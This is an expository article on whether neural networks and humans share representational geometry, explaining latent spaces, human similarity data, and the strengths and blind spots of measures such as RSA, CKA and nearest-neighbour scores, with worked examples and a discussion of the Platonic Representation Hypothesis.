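# Shared representational geometry between AI systems and humans, and whether it makes machine-to-human communication reliable

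## What latent geometry is and what the question asks

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image recognisers, turn their inputs into lists of numbers. Each list marks a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and similar inputs tend to end up near one another. For example, a photograph of a spaniel lies closer to one of a terrier than to one of a lorry. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have compared these patterns of distance between networks, and between networks and people, and have repeatedly found a partial resemblance. Some think this resemblance could provide a basis for machines to communicate their internal states to people reliably, while others doubt that it is enough for that.

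### From an input to a point

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called artificial neurons. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. For text, the model stores a starting list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). The result is a single number called the neuron's activation. The next layer does the same with the first layer's activations, and so on through the network. A layer that receives the list *x* therefore produces *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is the table of weights, *b* is the list of constants and *f* is the fixed function. Training adjusts *W* and *b* in every layer, over many examples, so that the last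 layer produces the right answer more often.

A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of all that layer's activations, listed in order. All the vectors the layer could produce make up its latent space, called "latent" because it appears in neither the input nor the output. The latent geometry is the pattern of distances and angles among these vectors. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) compares choosing a single layer to taking a snapshot of activity in one brain region at one moment. Each layer has its own latent space, so any statement about a model's geometry depends on which layer was chosen.

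### Why the axes drop out

Suppose two networks learn from the same pictures and classify them equally well. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives an illustration in which one network represents a fluffy Persian cat as 512 numbers, starting with 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other represents it as 2,048 numbers, starting with −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. Comparing the two lists number by number is pointless, because each network began from random weights and nothing in training ties a particular neuron to a particular property.

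A line of algebra shows how deep this freedom goes. Say the next step reads the vector *h* by multiplying it with a weight table *V*. Now rotate every vector in the space by *R*, and change the weights to *VR*⁻¹. The output is (*VR*⁻¹)(*Rh*) = *Vh*, exactly as before. The whole space has turned and the behaviour has not changed at all. (This holds in full only where the next step is linear. Where a function like *f* acts on each neuron separately, rotation is no longer free in general, though one can still reorder the neurons at will, and that alone is enough to spoil a neuron-by-neuron comparison.)

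An invented example with four words and two dimensions makes the point concrete. The distances in the last four columns hold in both systems.

| Word | Position in system A | Position in system B | to dog | to cat | to car | to truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (7, −3) | 0 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| cat | (5, 0) | (10, 1) | 5 | 0 | 13 | 12 |
| car | (0, 12) | (−2.6, 4.2) | 12 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
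| truck | (5, 12) | (0.4, 8.2) | 13 | 12 | 5 | 0 |

System B is system A rotated by about 53 degrees and shifted. In A, the second coordinate alone separates animals from vehicles, while in B that difference is spread across both coordinates. So "the second axis" has no single meaning across the two systems, but if the dog is nearer to the cat than to the truck in one system, it is in the other too.

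Trained networks resemble this toy example more closely than one might expect. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, observed that training with the same data and modelling choices from a new random start changes the latent space but not the angles between encodings. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, conclude more generally that a vector carries information only through its relations to all the other vectors. Researchers therefore compare tables of distances. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

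### How to obtain a human geometry

Psychologists can't read out a person's activations directly, so they ask people to judge similarity. In the simplest method, people rate pairs of items, and a procedure called multidimensional scaling then looks for an arrangement of points in which the pairs rated more alike lie closer together. But a hundred items already make 4,950 pairs. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, therefore had 63 people drag 100 photographs around a circular arena on a screen, placing similar ones close together. After the first round, the program again presented the subsets for which the evidence was weakest, for up to 45 minutes. The distances on the screen became the table of distances between pairs. In a separate session, the same people arranged written captions of the same scenes.

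Averaged over all participants, the picture and caption tables correlated at 0.781, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Simkova and colleagues instead compared individuals' tables pair by pair, the correlation was 0.161. Much of that drop must be noise, which averaging removes, but some may reflect real differences between people, whose arrangements varied more for captions than for pictures.

A second method replaces ratings with choices. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, showed people three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Somebody who removes the truck from dog, cat and truck has in effect judged dog and cat to be the most similar pair among the three. Covering every possible trio of the 1,854 objects would have required 1.06 billion choices. The researchers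 collected 4.70 million, from 12,340 people, and fitted 66 numbers to each object, one for each dimension, to predict the choices. Many of the dimensions are easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" or "dessert". The fitted geometry predicted about 64 per cent of choices. Guessing would predict 33 per cent, and people disagree with one another enough that no single model could predict more than about 68 per cent.

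People who saw the same trio twice repeated their choice about 86 per cent of the time. Memory may have inflated that figure, since they saw only 16 to 20 other trios in between, but the gap between 68 and 86 per cent suggests that a good part of how people judge similarity is personal. In this literature, "the human geometry" usually means the geometry of an average person, which may differ from that of the particular person receiving a machine's message.

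Brain recordings supply vectors more directly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and the amplitudes across a region's voxels form a list much like a layer's activations. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* treats electrode recordings the same way, with neurons or recording sites in place of voxels. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* shows clearly how firing turns into geometry, using cells in the human medial temporal lobe. For each picture, a neuron's score was its average firing in the second after the picture appeared, relative to its firing in the half second before pictures appeared. The scores of all neurons in a region formed a vector, and the distance between two pictures was 1 minus the correlation of their vectors. In every region,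 pictures from the same category lay closer together than pictures from different categories.

Tables of distances can be compared even when the measurements come from different instruments. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, stress this advantage. A direct comparison would first have to establish which neuron or voxel corresponds to which unit of the model, and this generally takes a separate experiment. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, recount an early case in which macaques with electrodes and people in a scanner looked at the same object images, and the tables from the corresponding part of the visual system matched.

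Brain data have the opposite weakness to the choice data. The fMRI part of the collection by Hebart and colleagues covers 8,740 images but only three people. Brains and judgements also do not give the same geometry. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that people tend to judge objects as similar when the objects produce similar activity patterns in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. But Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that the judgements separate human from non-human and man-made from natural more than that region does. A model can therefore match one human geometry without matching the other.

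### What would count as communication

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems' latent geometries match on the same inputs. It is different from value alignment, the project of building AI systems that act in accordance with human values. For example, a pharmacist and a poisoner may group drugs in exactly the same way but have different values. Some researchers argue that concepts have to match before values can, but the definition doesn't assume this.

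Machine-to-human communication here means that a person receives a message about a machine's internal state and can act correctly on it, including in new cases. Suppose a network flags chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and a radiologist is told that the flag depends on the drainage tube in the patient's chest. The tube is the treatment, so it is present only after someone has made the diagnosis. If the message is true and she understands it, she will stop trusting clear results for patients who have not yet been treated, and she will be right to do so even at another hospital that uses a different make of tube. A channel for such messages is reliable if people's actions on them turn out right at a known rate, for states and inputs that were not used to build the channel. The radiologist's feeling that she understands the network does not count as evidence of reliability, because a fluent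 but false message would produce the same feeling.

Some evidence links shared geometry to successful communication between people. Muttenthaler and colleagues review brain-scanning work on storytelling in which the listener's brain activity came to resemble the speaker's, but only when the listener understood. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the resemblance could be a result of understanding rather than its source, and the two people already shared a language. The same survey cites a finding that mismatched word meanings predict communication failures, which is closer to the evidence needed to argue that shared geometry makes machine-to-human communication reliable.

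### Five claims that run together

Between "the tables agree" and "the radiologist acts rightly" lie several claims, and writers on the subject often slide from one to another:

1. Similar geometry: the machine's table of distances and the human one largely agree on the same inputs.
2. Translatable spaces: somebody can find a function that carries points of one space to the corresponding points of the other, for new inputs too.
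3. Shared content: corresponding points are about the same thing.
4. Shared causal use: both systems do the same with that information when they produce their behaviour.
5. Successful communication: a person receives a message about the machine's state and acts rightly on it.

The toy table shows why similar geometry might not yield a translation. Swapping dog with car and cat with truck leaves every distance the same, so without labels nobody could tell from the distances alone which corner is the dog. Large real geometries are less symmetrical than a rectangle, but they also do not match perfectly. Two tables can correlate well because both keep animals far from vehicles, even if they disagree about the animals. A translation would then find the right group but the wrong animal. Translation also does not require similar distances. If system B is stretched tenfold along one axis, the two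 tables no longer match, but a simple function still maps each point back to its partner.

Translation between two spaces can work even if they represent different things, because it needs only a reliable correspondence. A town's daily temperatures predict its ice-cream sales fairly well, even though the sales figures are not about the weather. Two spaces could likewise map onto each other because the things they represent occur together in the data.

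Knowing what information a representation contains does not establish whether the system uses it. One layer of the X-ray network may encode the patient's age without any later layer using it, whereas a doctor would take age into account. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that representation and behaviour do not correspond one to one, since very different internal workings can produce identical output, just as two sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. The converse problem is more pressing here, because the same vector can lead to different behaviour when the weights that follow it differ.

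Even a machine that uses the right information in the way a person would still has to communicate it. Its state may contain distinctions for which the language has no words, a sentence carries far less information than a thousand numbers, and the reader may apply the sentence to cases where it is false. Yet reliable communication doesn't require any of the earlier claims to be true. A fuel gauge informs drivers reliably without sharing their geometry of concepts, because people agreed beforehand what the needle means. The question is worth asking because a shared geometry might provide a way to convey states for which nobody has agreed on a code in advance.

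### Who expects what

Optimists start from the idea that separate systems resemble one another because they learned from the same world. Phillip Isola of MIT, senior author of the paper that proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (the claim that capable models converge on one shared statistical model of reality), told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) reports a proof that models of a certain type, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to a single rotation if each training pair consists of two observations of one scene. For other pairs, the proof still limits how misaligned the models can be. A single rotation was then enough to join separately trained encoders into a program that writes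 image captions. These results cover only machines. Ramidi and Scharp include brain recordings in their case and add the step that matters most for communication, which is that anyone who knows what the points in one space refer to, and has the transformation into another, can work out what the other's points refer to. They are restrained optimists who hold that a common structure exists and bears on meaning, but leave open whether it is growing or accurate, and reject the idea that it captures the fundamental structure of reality.

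Some sceptics doubt the resemblance, or how far it extends. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who advised three of the Platonic paper's four authors, objected in Quanta Magazine that its test used Wikipedia pictures and captions, which by design contain much the same information, while most of what people see is hard to put into words. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago added that nobody knows what a more unusual dataset would show. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, treats convergence as the default and asks where representations diverge. Other sceptics would accept the resemblance but deny that it extends to meaning. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from text cannot understand what the words are about, however well it reproduces their patterns. Isola answers the first group that science looks for what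 systems have in common, because commonalities explain more than differences do. That may be a good policy for a theory of learning, but it is a poor one for a radiologist, because the machine's message will fail on the inputs where the two geometries differ, and she cannot tell from a high average score which inputs those are.

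## How similarity of geometry is measured, and what the scores leave out

To compare two systems, researchers show both the same *n* items and record the responses in two tables, *X* and *Y*, with a row for each item and a column for each neuron, voxel or other unit. A similarity measure reduces the two tables to a single number, so it ignores some of the differences between them. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, group the measures by how they work and list which differences each one ignores.

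Hardly anyone thinks the order of the neurons should affect a similarity score, and most researchers ignore rotations too, but they disagree about stretching. Some argue that a measure should ignore any invertible stretch, because the next linear layer could undo it without changing what the network does. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues replied in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that such a measure can't find meaningful similarities once a representation has more dimensions than there are items. They proposed CKA, which ignores rotation but not stretching.

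### Five measures

In the table below, *X* and *Y* are centred so that every column averages zero. *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ contain the inner products between items, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Measure | Formula | Perfect score | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | correlation between the two lists of pairwise distances | 1 | rotation, shift, uniform scaling; with rank correlation, anything that keeps the distances in order |
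| Linear CKA | Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²) | 1 | rotation, shift, uniform scaling |
| Procrustes distance | smallest ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖ over all rotations and reflections *Q* | 0 | rotation and shift; scaling too, if one first gives both tables the same size |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | Σ*s*ᵢ / (*nk*), where *s*ᵢ counts the items among *i*'s *k* nearest in both systems | 1 | anything that leaves each item's *k* nearest the same |
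| Linear predictivity (*R*²) | 1 − (smallest ‖*Y* − *XW*‖² over all weight tables *W*) / ‖*Y*‖² | 1 | any invertible stretch of *X*, but only rotation, shift and uniform scaling of *Y* |

RSA is a family of measures. The entry above assumes straight-line distances, but studies of brain recordings commonly use 1 minus the correlation as the distance. Rotation then changes the score, because the correlation subtracts each item's average over the neurons, and rotation changes that average. The second step, comparing the two sets of distances, also varies. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances by size, while other studies correlate the distances themselves.

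CKA unrolls each of the two tables of inner products into one long list and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists. This multiplies the tables entry by entry, which gives a lot of weight to items far from the average, because their inner products are large. Unlike the other three measures, Procrustes distance and linear predictivity fit a map from one space to the other and report how much the map fails to capture.

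### Five items by hand

Two of these measures can disagree even in an invented example with five items. Three systems each place the items on a line, so the distance between two items is the difference between their positions.

| System | dog | wolf | cat | lion | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

System A pairs the animals by family, dog with wolf and cat with lion. System B swaps the dog and the lion, so the pets form one pair and the wild animals the other. System C keeps A's pairs but puts the truck near the cat and lion and far from the dog and wolf. The ten distances follow, with their ranks in brackets.

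| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 (1) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
| cat–lion | 2 (2) | 4 (4) | 1 (1) |
| wolf–cat | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 22 (10) |
| dog–cat | 4 (4) | 2 (2) | 20 (8) |
| wolf–lion | 5 (5) | 1 (1) | 21 (9) |
| dog–lion | 6 (6) | 6 (6) | 19 (7) |
| lion–truck | 24 (7) | 30 (10) | 3 (3) |
| cat–truck | 26 (8) | 26 (8) | 4 (4) |
| wolf–truck | 29 (9) | 29 (9) | 18 (6) |
| dog–truck | 30 (10) | 24 (7) | 16 (5) |

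RSA with Spearman's correlation squares the difference in rank for each pair and adds up the squares. Between A and B the sum is 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 + 9 + 9 = 58, and the score is 1 − 6 × 58 / (10 × 99) = 0.65. Between A and C the sum is 150 and the score is 0.09. By RSA, B matches A much more closely than C does.

The nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1 gives the opposite result. In A, the dog and the wolf are nearest to each other, as are the cat and the lion, and the truck is nearest to the lion. All five nearest neighbours are the same in C, which scores 1, and all five are different in B (the truck's is now the dog), which scores 0.

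Both results are correct. A and B both place the truck far from every animal, which determines most of the ten comparisons, but they pair the animals differently. A and C pair the animals the same way but otherwise have little in common. Linear CKA gives the same ranking as RSA here, with scores of 0.89 for B and 0.20 for C.

Small choices within a measure also affect the scores. Correlating the distances themselves instead of their ranks raises RSA between A and B from 0.65 to 0.96, because the truck's large distances then count for more. With *k* = 2, the neighbour score is 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C, which reverses their earlier order, though with so few items chance alone would give 0.5.

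Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* that if two systems agree exactly on all distances, they must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every item's neighbours. The reverse implications don't hold. A nonlinear change that keeps all distances in order also keeps every item's neighbours the same, but it can still lower CKA. The implications also hold only when agreement is exact. A and B score 0.96 on one version of RSA, although no item has the same nearest neighbour in both.

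Even if two systems' distances only nearly agree, an item is certain to keep its *k* nearest neighbours when the gap between its *k*th smallest distance and the next smallest is more than twice the largest change in any of its distances between the two systems. The dog doesn't meet this condition, because its gap in system A is 4 − 1 = 3 and its distance to the truck changes by 6 in system B. Shi and colleagues point out that these gaps shrink as researchers add items, because more items crowd into the same space. A neighbour score with the same *k* therefore tests finer detail on 10,000 pictures than on 1,000.

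### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

The disagreements so far come from real differences in geometry. A harder problem for anyone who wants to learn about a system from its score is that the geometry can change a great deal while the behaviour stays the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how far linear CKA can fall in such a case. They took one set of representations, made a copy, and moved some of the points in the copy by a distance *c* in a single direction. As *c* grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

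ρ/(1 − ρ) × (‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / average squared length of all points) × √*D*

where ρ is the share of points that stay put and *D* is the effective number of dimensions (1 if all the variation lies along one line, and the full number if it spreads evenly). The further the group moves, the more its displacement dominates the copy's table of inner products, until the table records little except which points moved.

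The formula also covers a single outlier. Centring removes any shift that all points share, so moving one point has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way, and ρ becomes 1/*n*. With 10,000 items, an effective dimension of 25 and an outlier that began at an ordinary distance from the average, the limit is about 0.0005, so two representations that match on 9,999 of the items would score almost zero.

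Moving some of the points in a network's representation leaves the next layer's output unchanged if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move. Davari and colleagues tested a version of this on a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. They fitted flat boundaries between the classes in its last hidden layer, then moved one class in a direction that crossed none of them. CKA fell to nearly zero, although one linear classifier still sorted both the original and the altered points with more than 90 per cent accuracy. In an artificial test with two cube-shaped clouds of 10,000 points each, shifting one cloud brought CKA below 0.2, even though the points within each cloud kept their relative positions. A nonlinear version of CKA also fell, unless the researchers tuned it to register only very short distances.

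The researchers then retrained the photograph network to push its CKA scores towards a target they chose while keeping its original outputs. The target was a grid showing the CKA between every two layers, which is a common way to describe a network. Accuracy was 85.9 per cent before retraining, 85.5 per cent after they made all layers as similar as possible, and 85.4 per cent after they made them as dissimilar as possible. They also produced grids that resembled a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin, with accuracy between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. In the network whose layers they had made similar, training had moved part of one class away from everything else. This is the same change their theorem describes, although they had not specified it in the training.

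CKA can also overstate similarity. The early layers of a properly trained network had high CKA with those of a network trained on random labels and with those of an untrained network, although the image filters in these layers looked very different.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary comparisons. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never meet the transformations they studied, and the carrot result required retraining the network. But they also cite a naturally occurring case, in which a few dominant data points caused high CKA among the later layers of large networks. CKA correctly registers that the moved class has changed position, but it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of how similarly two networks behave. Davari and colleagues are most worried about models whose training history the user doesn't know, such as downloaded pretrained models.

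### Simple features take up most of the space

In Davari's experiments something unimportant changed the score, but something important can also have little effect on it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on strings of 32 zeros and ones to report two facts about each string, with a separate output for each fact. The easy fact was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd, which no single digit reveals. The network learned to report both perfectly, even for strings it had not seen in training.

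*Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature nevertheless accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, and the hard one for around 5 per cent. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still got the easy feature right every time but performed at chance on the hard one. Yet they could flip the network's answer about the hard feature by moving a representation along the corresponding direction, and this took a smaller push than flipping the easy answer.

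A little algebra shows what such a ratio does to a score. Suppose a network's space held only these two features, at right angles, with ten times as much variance for the easy one. Let *e* and *h* be the columns of their values, coded as +1 and −1. The table of inner products is then *K* = 10*ee*ᵀ + *hh*ᵀ. A second network that had never learned the hard feature would have *L* = *ee*ᵀ. If the features are balanced and independent, the cross terms vanish, and

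CKA = 10 / √(10² + 1²) = 0.995.

The first network's score against a third network that had learned only the hard feature would be 1/√101, or about 0.10. The second network could therefore lack half of what the first does with almost no effect on the score.

Real networks show the same pattern, though less cleanly. Lampinen and colleagues trained many networks on pairs of features and compared them with RSA. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums scored as less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple features. The results were qualitatively the same with cosine distance, which is less directly tied to variance.

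The order of learning explains part of the gap. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the representation. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest arises because networks can compute a complex feature in several ways. A network can tell whether exactly one of two digits is 1 by checking "at least one, but not both", or by checking "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate patterns, and no linear map converts one set into the other, so two networks that compute the same thing can look dissimilar. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern that could contribute to it, the gap disappeared.

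The bias does not always hold. In one task, residual networks, a common type of image recogniser in which each block adds its output to its input, represented shape with more variance than colour, though colour was easier to learn. With one popular training method and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one. All these networks were small and their tasks artificial, although Lampinen and colleagues cite similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

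Rarity has a similar effect. A feature present in 10 per cent of the training examples accounted for less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. This is partly arithmetic, since a yes-or-no property has a variance of 0.09 at 10 per cent and 0.25 at 50 per cent. But it still matters to a radiologist who needs to know whether a network relies on chest drains. If few of the X-rays show a drain, a network that relies on drains and one that doesn't use them could score nearly the same when compared with a doctor's geometry.

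### Why a flexible map finds more agreement

Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections, so it counts a stretched axis as a mismatch, while a linear regression can shrink the axis back because its weights are unconstrained. *Measuring the Measures* (2025), a comparison on 35 vision models, therefore treats linear predictivity as an upper bound on similarity, because it captures all the overlap that any linear map could reach. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the same point about ridge regression, which penalizes large weights but still compensates for changes that affect RSA and CKA scores.

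This helps with features that take up little variance. In the two-feature example, a regression from the full network to the one that computes only the hard feature has an *R*² of 1, where CKA was 0.10, because the regression can amplify the low-variance direction. When the full network is the one being predicted, the hard-only network explains 1/11 of its variance (0.09) and the easy-only network explains 10/11 (0.91). These scores again favor the high-variance feature, because *R*² weights errors by the variance of each feature in the network being predicted.

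The direction of prediction therefore matters when one of the systems is a person. A high *R*² from machine to human means that most of the variation in the human data can be predicted from the machine's representations. It doesn't measure how much else the machine represents, and the rest may be what people most need to hear about.

Flexible fitting can also match noise. If a model gives 2,048 numbers for each of 100 photographs, there are enough free weights to reproduce any target on those photographs, even a table of random numbers, unless the rows happen to be redundant. Kornblith and colleagues identified this problem. Researchers can guard against it by fitting the weights on some items and scoring the predictions on others, or by constraining the weights, as ridge regression does. Even on new items, success shows only that a conversion exists, not that the two geometries were alike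 before fitting.

### What several measures establish together

Shi and colleagues respond to these disagreements by treating each measure as a separate test and describing what two systems share by the full set of tests the pair passes. A high RSA score with a low neighbour score, as for systems A and B, suggests that the systems share broad categories but differ in the detail within them. The opposite pattern suggests that they share small groups but arrange them differently overall. If a regression predicts well on new items but the Procrustes distance is large, the systems probably contain much the same information in different proportions. Davari and colleagues also recommend using several measures and interpreting each result in terms of the kind of similarity it measures.

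The measures often agree on large contrasts. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) applied RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes to 27 representations and got similar rankings from all three, but much of that agreement came from the distance between trained models and the controls. Agreement fell markedly among the 16 representations left after removing the controls, and CKA changed the order most. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found a correlation of 0.91 between CKA and RSA scores across brain regions, but CKA scored a late visual region relatively higher than RSA did, and early visual areas relatively lower. The claim that trained models resemble people more than untrained ones do is therefore fairly safe whatever the measure, but the ranking of good models may depend on which measure is used.

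No similarity measure has proved best in general. The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) was built to compare measures, and *From Layers to Networks* (2026) used it to test new measures against 24 existing ones. In one kind of test, the researchers score all 45 pairs among ten networks that differ only in their random start, then check whether the pairs with higher scores also have more similar accuracy or outputs. The paper describes performance as "very task-dependent". The scores also have no natural units. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) observes that CKA values carry no intuitive meaning, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that two systems share 80 per cent of anything.

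Using several measures doesn't remove the bias towards simple features, because most of them share it. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. A measure could give every direction equal weight regardless of its variance, but most directions in a network are noise, which would then dominate the score.

Changing the items may reveal more than changing the formula. If the two-feature example is restricted to items with the same value of the easy feature, centring removes that feature, *K* reduces to *hh*ᵀ, and the CKA with the hard-only network rises from 0.10 to 1. For the X-ray network, this would mean comparing images that differ in the chest drain and as little else as possible. But somebody has to suspect the drain first, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that an important feature that takes up little variance can be hard to detect unless you already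 know to look for it.

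## Whether separately trained AI models come to share a geometry

Two copies of the same network trained from different random starts usually end up with similar geometries. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes much further, proposing that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and the events in the world that produced them are the objects.

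The hypothesis is that today's models resemble one another, that the resemblance grows as models improve, and that they are converging on a model of the world. Strong models could resemble one another for more mundane reasons. Developers train them on much the same web pages, and Huh and colleagues themselves point out that researchers favour systems that imitate human reasoning and designs that suit the available hardware.

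### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of this convergence. One is the number of tasks a model has to perform. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on average brightness, but naming animals and judging distances takes more information. Each added task rules out some representations, so fewer of them work for a general-purpose model. This applies to language models because predicting the next word across the whole internet involves a very large number of tasks.

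Another cause is capacity. If a best representation exists, two large networks may both reach it, while two small ones may fall short and settle on different approximations. But large networks could also solve the same tasks in needlessly complicated ways that differ from one another. Huh and colleagues address this possibility with a third cause, simplicity bias. Training tends to find simple solutions, and they conjecture that this tendency is stronger in bigger networks.

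These arguments make convergence plausible, but the argument from tasks can't establish it alone. Tasks constrain only a network's outputs, and many geometries can produce the same outputs, as Davari and colleagues showed in their retraining experiments. If networks do converge on one geometry, then, it must be mostly because of simplicity bias. The capacity argument assumes a single best representation without showing that there is one.

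### A proof for an idealised world

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens under strict assumptions. They model the world as a sequence of separate events that each modality records one-to-one, so every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either.

A network then sees pairs of observations from one modality. Some pairs come from nearby moments, and others join two moments picked independently. The network has to tell which kind each pair is, using only the inner product of the two vectors it produces. (This is a form of contrastive learning.) The best possible answer depends on how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance, so training pushes the inner products towards

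⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant.

The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information of *a* and *b*. Suppose dogs make up 10 per cent of all observations and leads 5 per cent. If they occurred independently, they would appear together in 0.5 per cent of nearby pairs. If they actually appear together in 2 per cent, the value is log 4, or about 1.4. If cats are as common as dogs but appear with leads in only 0.1 per cent of pairs, the value for cats and leads is log 0.2, or about −1.6. Ignoring the constant, the vector for "lead" then has a positive inner product with the vector for "dog" and a negative one with the vector for "cat".

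A second network could learn from captions instead. The word "dog" appears exactly when a picture of a dog does, so the captions have the same co-occurrence statistics as the pictures. The two networks would therefore learn the same inner products, apart from the constant. Centring removes the constant, so their linear CKA would be exactly 1.

The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect training and a world regular enough for vectors with these inner products to exist. Language models also learn by predicting words rather than by sorting pairs, although Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that prediction picks up similar statistics. The most demanding condition is that every modality records everything. A caption that reads "dog on a lead" leaves out the breed, the weather and the street. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".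 For such cases they suggest a weaker claim, that two models align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity.

The idealised picture seems to fit colour fairly well. Huh and colleagues counted how often pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and arranged the colours so that those that often occurred together lay close together. They did something similar with language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both arrangements roughly resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. Colour is a favourable test, though, because colours are simple and both photographs and text contain plenty of information about them.

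### The 2024 experiment

Huh and colleagues first tested full-sized models by comparing 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 10. Models that could solve more of 19 standard vision tasks had more similar neighbourhoods, while weak models differed from one another. However, many of the 78 had learned from artificial images, so some differed in their training data as well as their competence.

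The better-known part compared image models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The image model received each picture and the language model received its caption. The score measured how many of a picture's ten nearest pictures had captions that were also among the ten nearest to its own caption. The researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher against the image models.

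The scores were low in absolute terms. The highest was about 0.16, meaning the two models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 (10/1,023), so chance does not explain the agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a sign of major differences.

The researchers first used CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, and then switched to the neighbour score. They argued that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity a model assigns to an orange and Bill Gates hardly matters. The argument is reasonable, but they made it after seeing CKA's weak result, so other researchers needed to test the finding.

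### What unrelated models can score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) began that test in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by asking what similarity score two models get when they have nothing in common. Their CKA score can be very high.

Take *n* items and give each of them *d* random numbers from a standard normal distribution, then do the same again, independently, for a second system. An item's inner product with itself is close to *d*, because it adds up *d* squares that average 1. The inner product of two different items averages zero, and its square averages *d*. The table *K* therefore has *n* diagonal entries near *d* and about *n*² other entries whose squares average *d*:

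Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² ≈ *nd*² + *n*²*d* = *nd*(*n* + *d*)

The same holds for the second table, *L*. When CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, the off-diagonal products are positive as often as negative and cancel out, but the diagonal ones are all positive and add up to *nd*². The score is then

CKA ≈ *nd*² / [*nd*(*n* + *d*)] = *d*/(*n* + *d*).

Centring doesn't change this. The expected sums become (*n* − 1)*d*² and (*n* − 1)*d*(*n* + *d*), which have the same ratio. With *d* = 4,096 and *n* = 1,024, pure noise scores about 0.8. In so many dimensions, random points all lie about equally far apart, and CKA counts this shared, featureless arrangement as similarity.

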